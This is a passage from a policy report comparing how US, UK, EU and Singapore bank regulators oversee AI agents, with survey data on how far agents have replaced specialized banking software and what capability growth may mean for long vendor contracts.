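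The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a presidential order and uses it for anything that US law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not imply that a machine outperforms people. The agency used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The framework's 16 components fall under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column of the table shows how they apply to the hypothetical onboarding agent.

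| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | For the onboarding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | It may ask for documents but not open accounts |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | The bank accepts a client it should have refused |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | It can't open files on the client's takeover plans |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | The head of onboarding reviews its errors each week |
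| Resilience | How the bank copes with a failure | Staff can take over if the model goes down |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | The bank keeps logs and repeats its tests |

The framework also includes a method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, the degree of human oversight, and "transfer of agency", the OCC's term for how much power to act the bank has given the AI. These factors matter more than the technology's sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

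Under this approach, the onboarding agent's risk can change even if its software stays the same. If it drafts a recommendation and an employee decides, a mistake may do no harm. If it can open accounts, a mistake takes effect immediately, though the bank can close the account. If it can also release the client's first payment, the bank may not get the money back. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh, along with data sensitivity and the range of the agent's permissions.

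The framework covers a human in the loop and a human "on the loop", who watches the agent work without approving each action and has the authority and practical ability to step in. That ability depends on how many cases the agent handles. If an agent settles 600 cases an hour, its supervisor has six seconds for each, so the bank can't rely on the supervisor to catch individual mistakes. The supervisor might still notice a sudden jump in approvals and stop the agent.

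The framework brings back some of the validation that the April guidance left out for agents. According to Morrison Foerster, some model-risk principles may be useful for AI, but a bank can adapt how much it tests, how often, and how independent the testers are. These choices should depend on the possible consequences, how fast the model changes, how much its answers vary, and whether an outside supplier keeps updating it. A team could reasonably test its own drafting tool, but an agent that approves clients would need testers who don't report to the head of onboarding.

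A bank may document an agent's purpose and reassess its risk after a material change, which could include a new version of the vendor's model. It may revisit its privacy checks when it changes vendors. Its internal reports may cover concentrated dependence on a vendor, such as eight agents that all rely on one vendor's model. The bank may also test whether it can suspend an agent and continue the work another way.

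The framework is not binding on banks, and they need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks typically follow such guidance closely, Schroeder notes. A compliance officer who knows what an examiner may ask will usually prepare an answer. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong payment is an operational failure whether an agent or a clerk makes it, and an unlawful refusal of credit is likewise a compliance failure in either case.

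The framework favours layering agents on top of specialized systems rather than replacing them, because controls can grow stricter as the bank gives the agent more authority. A bank needs fewer controls if the agent only drafts a decision than if it makes the decision. The framework also weakens an odd incentive in the April guidance. If a national bank replaced its credit score with an agent, the agent would fall outside the guidance's definition of a model, but the bank's examiner could still ask what happens when the agent is wrong.

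### Depending on an outside supplier

Even if a bank tests a model well, the company that supplies it brings separate risks. In September 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace their 2023 text. They had planned to take comments until November 16, but extended the period three days before that deadline (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

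Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shift in focus from detailed procedures to the largest risks. Under the 2023 guidance, banks should list all their third-party relationships and oversee "critical activities" more closely. Under the proposal, a bank could leave out minor suppliers and would focus on higher-risk relationships. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law, or if disruption is reasonably likely and could materially harm the bank's finances. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" of its own risks.

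Suppose the onboarding agent's supplier has a week-long outage. If staff can take over, new clients wait longer but the bank breaks no law, so the relationship is probably not higher-risk. If the bank has let those staff go and starts accepting clients without proper identity checks, the same outage leads to violations.

This test works less well for a faulty update. If a new version of the model overlooks more of a client's owners, the service keeps running, but the bank may accept hundreds of clients it should have questioned. A bank that considered only outages could rate the supplier as low-risk and miss the more serious problem.

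The proposal could make it easier for banks to buy from young companies. The agencies accept that some readers took the 2023 guidance as a warning against newer suppliers. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a supplier's short history or its refusal to share certain information. The agencies had financial technology companies in mind, but AI companies also tend to be young and secretive. The change would also help small vendors of specialized software, so it doesn't clearly favour agents.

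Banks could also manage third-party risk through a consortium. If ten banks use the same model for onboarding, they could share a test set that takes 1,500 hours to prepare, with each contributing 150 hours. Each bank would still have to test its own instructions, data and permissions, because the same model can behave differently in another bank's agent.

The new guidance would not be binding either. But a bank would remain liable for regulated activities its suppliers carry out for it, so it could not blame Anthropic or OpenAI for a missed sanctions match.

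### State examiners

The OCC's framework does not cover state-chartered banks, which answer to a state agency and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Goldman Sachs and BNY have long run their main US banks under New York charters.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of these banks are small. On September 16, 2026, the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a guide with questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request, and risk tiers. The guide is for state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies, according to the group's announcement on Targeted News Service.

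The guide fills two gaps in the April guidance. It applies to banks with far less than $30 billion in assets. It also covers generative AI, which the federal text does not, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, states were making AI part of routine examinations and telling banks how they were expected to document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

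Some state-chartered banks may therefore face conflicting expectations. A state examiner may ask for detailed records of how the bank uses an agent, while an FDIC examiner has instructions to worry less about documentation. A bank that has to satisfy both will probably keep the records. That work could lead a small bank with no AI specialists to buy an agent from its existing software vendor, which can supply the same documents to all its clients.

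### Binding rules or existing tools

The federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agents outside their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator worries that these policies could hinder oversight as AI makes some threats worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

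Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have usable tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely, though he acknowledges that the recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. The OCC's framework similarly adds questions about AI to existing examinations.

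The two sides disagree mainly about whether examiners can make a bank fix a problem before it does damage. Suppose an examiner finds that the onboarding agent skipped an identity check on 40 clients, none of whom turned out to be criminals. The bank may have broken the law on identifying clients, so the examiner has clear grounds to act. The grounds are weaker if an agent that forecasts how much cash the bank will need has never been tested on a crisis. No specific law requires that test and the bank hasn't lost money, so the examiner would have to argue that the risk is material, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong. Examiners' existing tools are stronger where a law already covers the agent's task.

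The regulators said they left agents out because the technology is changing quickly, which is also an argument against detailed binding rules. A federal rule usually takes a year or more to write, and several new models may appear in that time, so a rule that named particular tests could soon require banks to run the wrong ones. A rule based on consequences would stay useful longer. For example, it could require a bank to be able to stop any agent that can move customers' money, whatever model the agent runs on.

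Binding rules might not slow the move to agents. Some banks hesitate because they don't know how much testing is enough, and a clear minimum would give them an answer. It would also protect a careful bank from losing business to a rival that saves money by testing less.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative AI and agents. The request would collect evidence and opinions but would not impose new duties by itself. The most useful replies would include error rates and validation costs from banks that have run an agent alongside a specialized system. Banks have mostly kept these figures private so far.

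## Rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

US bank regulators left agents out of their model-risk guidance, and the OCC later gave its examiners separate questions to ask about AI. Regulators elsewhere have not made a similar exemption. A large UK bank probably has to treat an agent as a model. In the European Union, a bank's duties depend mostly on what the agent does and who supplies it. Singapore's new guidelines cover every kind of AI, but they don't take effect until October 2027.

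### The UK's wider definition of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the UK's banks. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk, which took effect in May 2024. They apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Most of the largest UK banks have this permission, unlike most small ones. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) describes limiting the principles to banks with this permission as a change made after consultation.

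The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) defines a model in terms similar to the American definition, but allows its output to be "quantitative or qualitative". An onboarding agent fits this definition, though the definition doesn't mention agents. The agent's language model is a statistical method because it calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a request for a missing passport is a qualitative output. The definition also covers a "system, or approach", so a bank would have a weak argument that an agent's tools and permissions make it more than a model.

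The PRA also tells banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The sanctions screen that falls outside the US guidance could therefore come under some of the UK principles. A UK bank gains little by choosing or avoiding an agent just to change which rules apply.

Under the principles, approving an agent still takes more work than approving a simple rule engine. Banks must sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and test those in the higher tiers more thoroughly. A model can count as more complex if it uses unstructured data, such as scanned documents, or is hard to explain, and both are true of an onboarding agent.

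A bank must also check that a vendor's model meets the bank's own validation standards and that the vendor's data are relevant to the bank's use. This is difficult with a language model whose training data are secret. The bank can more easily test its own use of the model and compare the results with what happens to its clients.

A bank needs to record each model in its inventory, including the model's "operating boundaries", the conditions under which the bank expects it to work acceptably. A credit score's boundaries usually follow from the range of past data behind it, but the bank would probably have to define an agent's by task, for example work on UK-registered companies whose documents are in English. Retired models stay in the inventory too, and the PRA suggests that a bank could use one as a challenger, comparing its results with those of its successor. A UK bank that replaced a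 scoring model with an agent might therefore keep running the old model as a check.

### A senior manager's name on the agent

In the UK, each bank covered by SS1/23 must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk and record this in the manager's statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule and the manager responsible for that area did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine the manager.

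In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new core banking system run by a sister company. The system failed, and many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. The case involved neither AI nor SS1/23, but a manager who approves an agent also has to rely on a supplier.

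Personal liability probably makes managers more cautious about replacing specialized systems than about layering agents on top of them. If an agent drafts a recommendation and an employee approves it, the manager can point to that approval as a reasonable step. Without an employee's approval, the manager needs stronger evidence from tests. But keeping an old system isn't always safe, since a manager may also have to answer for a foreseeable failure.

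UK regulators have mostly chosen to apply existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized this as a wait-and-see approach. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including guidance on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI. By October the Bank of England was pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of fears about cyberattacks and rogue agents, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

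### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, sets its strictest requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. The creditworthiness category does not cover fraud detection or lending to companies. The category applies to both boosted trees and language models.

Lenders originally had to comply by August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The amendments agreed in 2026 moved the deadline for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

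The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. Before a credit-scoring system goes into use, its provider must:

- describe its design, its training data and its known risks
- test its accuracy and security
- build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee and override it
- assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database.

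The lender has duties even if another company is the provider. Before first using the system, it must assess in writing how the system could affect applicants' rights. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how staff will supervise the system and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. The lender must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Refused applicants can ask what part the system played in the decision.

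These duties give some lenders a reason to stay with a specialist vendor. If a lender buys a finished credit score, the vendor is the provider and can spread the cost of the paperwork over all its clients. If the lender sets up a general agent to judge applicants, the lender becomes the provider, because it has given a general tool a high-risk purpose. It then has to describe training data it has never seen, although the Act requires AI companies to give business customers some technical documentation. A lender that rebuilt the score with a coding agent would also be the provider, but it would know what data it had used. Many large lenders already build their own scores, so for them only the secret training data is a new problem.

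The Act also favours systems that are already running. A credit-scoring model in use before the December 2027 deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, whereas an agent that replaced it in 2028 would have to meet every requirement from the start. Some lenders may therefore keep old models longer. Others may rush to launch new ones before the deadline, leaving less time for testing.

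An agent that only prepares information for a credit decision is harder to classify. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes evaluating their finances. Copying an income from a payslip is probably exempt, but deciding which part of a freelancer's income is likely to last probably isn't.

### DORA and the suppliers behind the agent

Most other agents in EU banks fall outside the high-risk category, but the technology they run on is subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and submit it to their supervisors. The contracts must specify, among other things, where the supplier processes data and when the bank can terminate.

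The rules are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function". That includes any function whose failure or defective performance would seriously impair the bank's compliance with financial law. Onboarding probably qualifies, because a bank that identifies its clients badly can break money-laundering rules. Defective performance also includes the effects of a bad model update, which a bank could overlook under the proposed US third-party guidance.

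For these functions, the bank needs a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. Suppose ten employees, each working eight hours a day, use an agent to process 400 client files daily, spending 12 minutes on each. Without the agent, each file would take an hour, so if the supplier suddenly withdraws the model, the team can process only 80 files a day. After 20 working days, 6,400 files are waiting. The bank could keep a second supplier's model ready, but it would have to test that model as well. It could also keep more trained staff than it normally needs, which would use up some of the savings.

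DORA makes layering easier than replacement, because a bank that keeps its old software running has something to fall back on. It also strengthens the case for rebuilding, because a matching engine written by a coding agent keeps working if the bank loses access to the agent. A rented matching engine needs its own exit plan if it supports a critical function.

DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities oversee suppliers directly if many financial firms depend on them. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises, recommend changes and impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG's data business, and Amazon's and Google's cloud companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were not on it. A bank can use Claude through either cloud, so the authorities may oversee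 the company that hosts a model but not the one that trains it.

### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), began consulting on its AI guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from October 7, 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, staff skills and technology by October 7, 2028. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) adds that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

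Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) aren't binding law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore* describes the draft AI guidelines. MAS wanted firms to list every AI use case, system and model, and to rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, with stricter controls for uses that rated higher. The final guidelines keep the principle that controls should match the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

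In July 2026, MAS and the industry published a white paper on controls that operate while an agent is working, rather than checks before launch. It covers how a firm authorizes an agent's actions, when a person must step in, and what the firm records at each decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). In one use, agents make routine payments within preset limits.

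Clients may have agents too. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned the public in November not to give agents their financial account login details. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check who an agent represents and what it is allowed to do. An onboarding team may eventually have to identify the client's agent as well as the client.

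### One onboarding agent in three places

Suppose an international bank wants to use the same onboarding agent in London, Frankfurt and Singapore. The agent reads companies' documents, emails the companies about anything missing and drafts a recommendation for an employee to approve. It runs on a language model from an outside supplier, and the bank uses its own capital models. The table shows what the bank has to prepare, on top of the identity checks that anti-money-laundering law requires in all three places. The Singapore column lists requirements from the draft guidelines, on the assumption that the final version kept them.

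| | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | The agent probably counts as a model | It depends on an outside technology service | It is AI |
| Register | Purpose, limits, test results and people responsible | The supplier's contract | The use case, system and model |
| Tests before use | Independent validation, including of the bank's own use of the model | Security and continuity | In proportion to the risk |
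| Who is accountable | A named senior manager | The bank's management body | The board and senior management |
| If the supplier fails | An exit plan, if the outsourcing is material | A tested exit plan, if onboarding is a critical function | A contingency plan |
| Notice to clients | No AI-specific notice | Clients must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | No general AI notice |
| In force | Since 2024 for models | Since 2025 for DORA and August 2026 for the notice | From October 2027, in stages |

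The UK has the most demanding tests for this agent, and the EU has the most detailed requirements for its supplier. In the United States, the bank would choose its own tests and might have to defend them to an examiner.

If the bank also let the agent decide which consumers could have a loan, the EU's rules would become the strictest of the three. From December 2027, the bank would need the full documentation for a high-risk system. In the UK and Singapore, the bank would move the agent to a higher risk tier and test it more, but the same principles would apply.

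A bank could prepare one set of documents to satisfy all three jurisdictions. A log of the agent's actions and a test set would be useful in each. The additional cost of each jurisdiction's rules is therefore smaller than the table suggests, at least for a bank that already has to meet the UK's standards.

### Whether stricter rules have slowed the switch

ASIFMA (2026), a trade group with about 150 members in Asia's financial markets, warned MAS that a full AI inventory could create an "immense operational burden" and deter firms from adopting new tools. It also noted that the draft was unclear about whether several agents running on one system needed separate entries. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters called the draft less prescriptive than the AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work.

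ASIFMA gave no figures, and its members would benefit from lighter rules. Its argument is more convincing for small tools than for large ones. If each inventory entry took ten hours at $100 an hour, entries for 200 agents would cost a bank $200,000. An onboarding agent that saved $2.5 million a year would easily justify the $1,000 cost of its entry. But a tool that saved one employee ten minutes a week would save only about eight hours in its first year, less than the ten hours spent writing its entry.

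There is little evidence that the rules have slowed replacement. Singapore's guidelines and the EU's duties for credit scoring haven't taken effect, so they could have slowed it only by making firms cautious in advance. Banks are using language models even where rules are already in force. Barclays, a UK bank, runs client emails through Claude, and BNP Paribas, a French bank, is among those using such models to build trading bots. Neither is a case of replacement, but nor are most of the public American cases, even though US banks have had an exemption since April. This suggests accuracy, integration costs and the fear of losses matter more than model-risk rules.

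This comparison is limited because the exemption is less than eight months old and banks don't announce the projects they abandon. An international bank may also design its agents to meet the strictest country's rules and use them everywhere. UK or EU rules could then be slowing its American projects too, and comparing countries would not reveal it.

Banks already have better evidence in their own records. A bank that launched the same agent in New York, London and Frankfurt knows when each office requested and received approval, and how much of the delay came from regulation. In the UK, SS1/23 covers only banks with permission to use internal capital models, so researchers could also compare these banks with others of similar size. However, banks with permission usually have more experience managing models, which may also make them quicker to adopt agents.

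## How far substitution has gone across the industry

Most large financial firms now use AI in some form, but few surveys measure whether they have switched off an older system. The closest official data come from the US Census Bureau and cover all industries. In the winter of 2025–26, about 16% of American businesses that used AI used it for work that software or equipment had previously done.

### Counting the firms that use AI

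The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI, up from 58% in 2022, according to Tech Monitor. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses, up from 17%, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The regulators counted machine learning as AI, so a bank with one fraud model and no language model would have counted as an AI user.

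In the UK survey, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those answers predate most of the agents that banks have deployed. The 2026 edition asks about agents and was open to firms until July 31, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). No results appear to be public yet.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in finance and insurance at 33.9% in early May, compared with 19.8% for all businesses. About 39% of finance and insurance businesses expected to use AI within six months. Neither finance figure had changed significantly since December.

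Other surveys give very different figures for AI use. Statistics Canada (2026) found that 40.4% of finance and insurance businesses used AI. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both the regulators' 75% and an official survey that found 21% in finance and real estate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that more than 80% of financial firms used AI and 52% were experimenting with agents, according to Retail Banker International. The software vendor Finastra found that 99% of UK financial firms used AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* (2026).

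| Firms surveyed | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US finance and insurance | May 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 33.9% |
| Canadian finance and insurance | Second quarter of 2026 | Use in producing goods or services in the past year | 40.4% |
| UK finance and real estate | Early 2025 | Adoption of AI | 21% |
| UK regulated financial firms | 2024 | Use of AI | 75% |
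| Financial firms worldwide | 2026 | Use of AI to some extent | Over 80% |
| Financial firms worldwide | 2026 | Experiments with agents | 52% |

The first five rows measure use, and the last measures trials. None of them shows how many firms have let an agent act without approval or have retired a specialized system.

Firm size explains much of the spread. Suppose a country has 90 small financial firms, of which 30% use AI, and ten large ones, of which 80% do. Then 35% of all the firms use AI. If the large firms employ 80% of the staff, 70% of all staff work at a firm that uses AI. The Census figure is calculated like the 35%, with a two-person insurance agency counting as much as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance and two other sectors.

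Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) notes that the national rate rose from about 10% to 20% when the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses payments instead, and reports that 46.6% of businesses in its spending data use AI. But a payment shows only that a firm has access to a tool, and payment data misses employees who use free ones.

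A firm that uses AI may use it for very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of AI-using firms across all sectors applied it to three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Garcia Luna found lower use in legal and compliance work. A bank counts as an AI user whether it uses a chatbot to write advertisements or an agent to onboard clients.

### What supervisors and outside analysts see

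The OCC has a closer view because its examiners work inside banks. In its spring 2026 risk report, it said the use of generative AI and agents was "generally limited to specific use cases" with guardrails and human accountability, according to ProSight. Most uses were meant to improve productivity or customer experience, and the OCC expected that banks might later extend them to material financial decisions, according to Goodwin. Banks of all sizes were still exploring the technology by the fall report, released on November 12, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026). The OCC did not publish a count of agents that act alone or of systems they have replaced.

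The research firm Evident publishes an independent index that scores large banks largely on public evidence, such as their AI staff, research and disclosures. A bank could rank highly without retiring any software, so Evident's interviews with bankers are more useful for judging substitution. Finadium's *Evident* reports the research firm's view that banks were overpromising on agents and underdelivering. Even BNY and Capital One kept people involved at every step. One executive said the hardest part was connecting to the bank's mainframes and other software. The interviews probably date from 2025, so banks may have made progress since.

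### Claims of an agentic bank

In *An agentic bank?*, an October 2026 Risk.net investigation into banks' claims about agents, Alexander and Xiao found no clear definition of agents and no clear way to gauge the return on investment. They advised readers to take claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt".

Armand Angeli of DFCG, a French network of finance chiefs, complains in Global Finance's *AI In Finance* that people often mistake assistants and scripts for agents, and that very few true uses exist. For example, a bank might have an assistant that drafts emails, a script that copies figures between two screens, and a language model that investigates payment breaks with several tools. Only the language model is a general-purpose agent, but the bank could report one, two or three agents. Some of the 52% of firms that a survey found were experimenting with agents may therefore be experimenting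 with scripts.

Banks and their suppliers describe more progress. The trade group techUK insists in *Agents of Change* (2026) that the deployments it covers "are not pilots" but live systems with measurable results. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank credits agents with speeding up corporate lending, so that clients no longer wait weeks for a decision. Such claims can be true even if agents have replaced no specialized systems. An agent that drafts a credit analysis can save days while the bank keeps its rating model, loan system and ledger.

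Returns are hard to measure because saved time doesn't always become money. If an agent cuts the work on a credit memo from ten hours to six, the credit team may feel much more productive. But if the bank makes the same number of loans with the same staff, its revenue per employee hasn't changed. In a survey of nearly 750 executives across all industries, companies reported productivity gains from AI averaging 1.8% in 2025, but the gains researchers calculated from revenue and employment were much smaller (Fortune, 2026). The benefits may take longer to show up in revenue.

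Uncertainty about how much agents save and how often they fail affects replacement more than adoption. A bank can try an agent without knowing either, since the trial is cheap and the old system still works, but it needs to know both to justify switching the old system off.

### Looking for retired software

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) comes closest to measuring substitution directly. It asks whether a business used AI in the last six months "to perform operations previously performed by existing software or equipment". Nationally, 16.1% of AI-using businesses answered yes, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Since about 18% of businesses used AI, that is roughly 3% of all businesses.

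A bank could answer yes to the survey and still run its old software. For example, an agent might take over ranking alerts from a rule engine while the engine continues to raise them. The survey also counts machine learning as AI, so OCBC's switch from rules to a scoring model would count as a yes even though no agent was involved.

The Census Bureau asked a similar question two years earlier. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that 19.6% of AI-using firms had given AI such work, and that 33.5% of firms planning to use AI expected to do so within six months. The later figure of 16.1% covers a different group of users, so it doesn't show that the forecast failed. About 5% of firms used AI in early 2024, compared with 18% in the later survey, whose broader wording also brought in lighter users. If a third of the early users gave AI such work,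 as expected, a rate of 9% among the newer users would bring the average to 16.1%.

The North Carolina analysis concludes that AI is more likely to replace software than employee tasks. Only 10.1% of AI-using businesses reported that it had replaced employee tasks. This would be surprising given the cases in finance, where agents have mostly taken over people's work. The questionnaire may explain part of the difference, because businesses answered yes or no about software but ticked boxes on a list for tasks, and people tend to skip boxes. In the earlier survey, which asked about each separately, more businesses reported replacing employee tasks (26.6%) than software.

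Large banks may also be unable to say whether agents have replaced their specialized systems. In 2024, firms employing 37% of the workers at AI-using firms didn't know whether AI had replaced any employee tasks. Someone in a bank's finance department is unlikely to know which of the bank's thousands of programs an agent has made redundant.

Beyond this survey, the direct evidence is very thin:

- **Cancelled licences:** There is no public count of software licences that banks have cancelled because of agents. Vendors such as FactSet publish retention rates, but these don't show why a client left.
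- **Retired systems:** There is no public count of these either. Large UK banks must keep retired models in their inventories, so the PRA could produce one for models.
- **Technology budgets:** Banks usually publish total spending, without separating the tools that agents might replace. Even a smaller licence bill could reflect a discount or a cheaper vendor.
- **Vendor renewals:** Vendors sometimes describe these in earnings calls, but no industry-wide series shows whether contracts are getting shorter or smaller.

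Payment records could help show whether firms are replacing specialized software with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used business spending data to study whether firms were substituting AI for labour. A researcher could use the same kind of data to look for firms that start paying an AI company and then stop paying a software vendor. Large banks would be hard to include because they pay for major systems through negotiated contracts rather than company cards.

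Official figures on substitution will not improve quickly. The Census Bureau plans to repeat its AI supplement and move three AI questions into its regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The three questions cover generative AI and employment but not software replacement.

### Why use can spread faster than replacement

A bank can give staff an AI agent in weeks, but it may have to wait years to cancel the software the agent is meant to replace. Suppose a bank decides in January 2027 that an agent could replace its reconciliation software, whose contract ends that September. Integration and testing take nine months and parallel running takes another six, so the agent can't take over until April 2028 and the bank has to renew the contract. It could negotiate a short extension, probably at a higher price, but if the vendor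 offers only a three-year term, the bank will keep paying until September 2030. In the meantime, surveys would count the bank as an AI user even though it hadn't cancelled any software.

Staff can also keep an old system in use. An analyst who has trusted a tool for ten years may check the agent's answers against it. If 90 analysts stop using the tool but ten still need it for difficult cases, a bank with a company-wide licence can't cancel it. Those ten analysts' reluctance to give up the tool is partly rational, since they may be using it to catch the agent's mistakes.

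The older software can also hold the agent back. Singh (2026) argues in *Bankers are asking the wrong questions about artificial intelligence* that the biggest barrier is the state of the systems AI helps automate, rather than what AI can do. Fixing those systems first may make the agent work better, but it also gives the bank a new reason to keep them.

Earlier technologies also spread slowly. The Economic Innovation Group notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. The comparison is limited because a bank can install an agent without rebuilding its offices or buying machinery.

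### Capability growth and three-year contracts

Long contracts look less reassuring for vendors if agents improve enough before the contracts expire. In November 2026, the AI evaluator METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If that trend continues, time horizons will double ten times during a three-year contract, an increase of about 1,000-fold. A bank that tested an agent before signing would then know little about the agents available at renewal.

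A bank needs an agent that completes far more than half of its tasks, and the same trend would make agents more reliable. If an agent with a time horizon of *h* is equally likely to fail in each minute of its work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then complete 23-minute tasks 99% of the time, but reach 99.9% only on tasks of about two minutes. To complete a half-hour task 99.9% of the time, it would need a horizon of about 350 hours. At METR's rate, models would reach that horizon around the end of 2027, well before a three-year contract signed today expires.

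This estimate is probably too optimistic for much of a bank's work. METR mostly tests software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Even a far more capable model can't settle a reconciliation break if no record shows which side is right. The bank would also still have to test the model on its own cases.

Rapid progress can delay a bank's switch to a general-purpose agent. If integration, testing and parallel running take 15 months, the time horizon of the best models will have grown about 18-fold by the end. The bank must then either launch an outdated agent or test a new one.

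FactSet's clients have been signing longer contracts. If banks began to insist on one-year renewals or a right to leave early, that would be an earlier sign of replacement than a wave of cancellations.

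## What the pace of substitution means for safety

Banks have switched off few specialized systems so far, and long contracts will protect many of the rest until about 2029. But if agents keep improving at their recent rate, many banks could then replace the same kinds of systems within a year or two. The danger would depend on how much power the agents hold, how often they fail, whether they fail in the same way at many banks, and whether the banks can still do the work without them.

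### The parts of safety exposure

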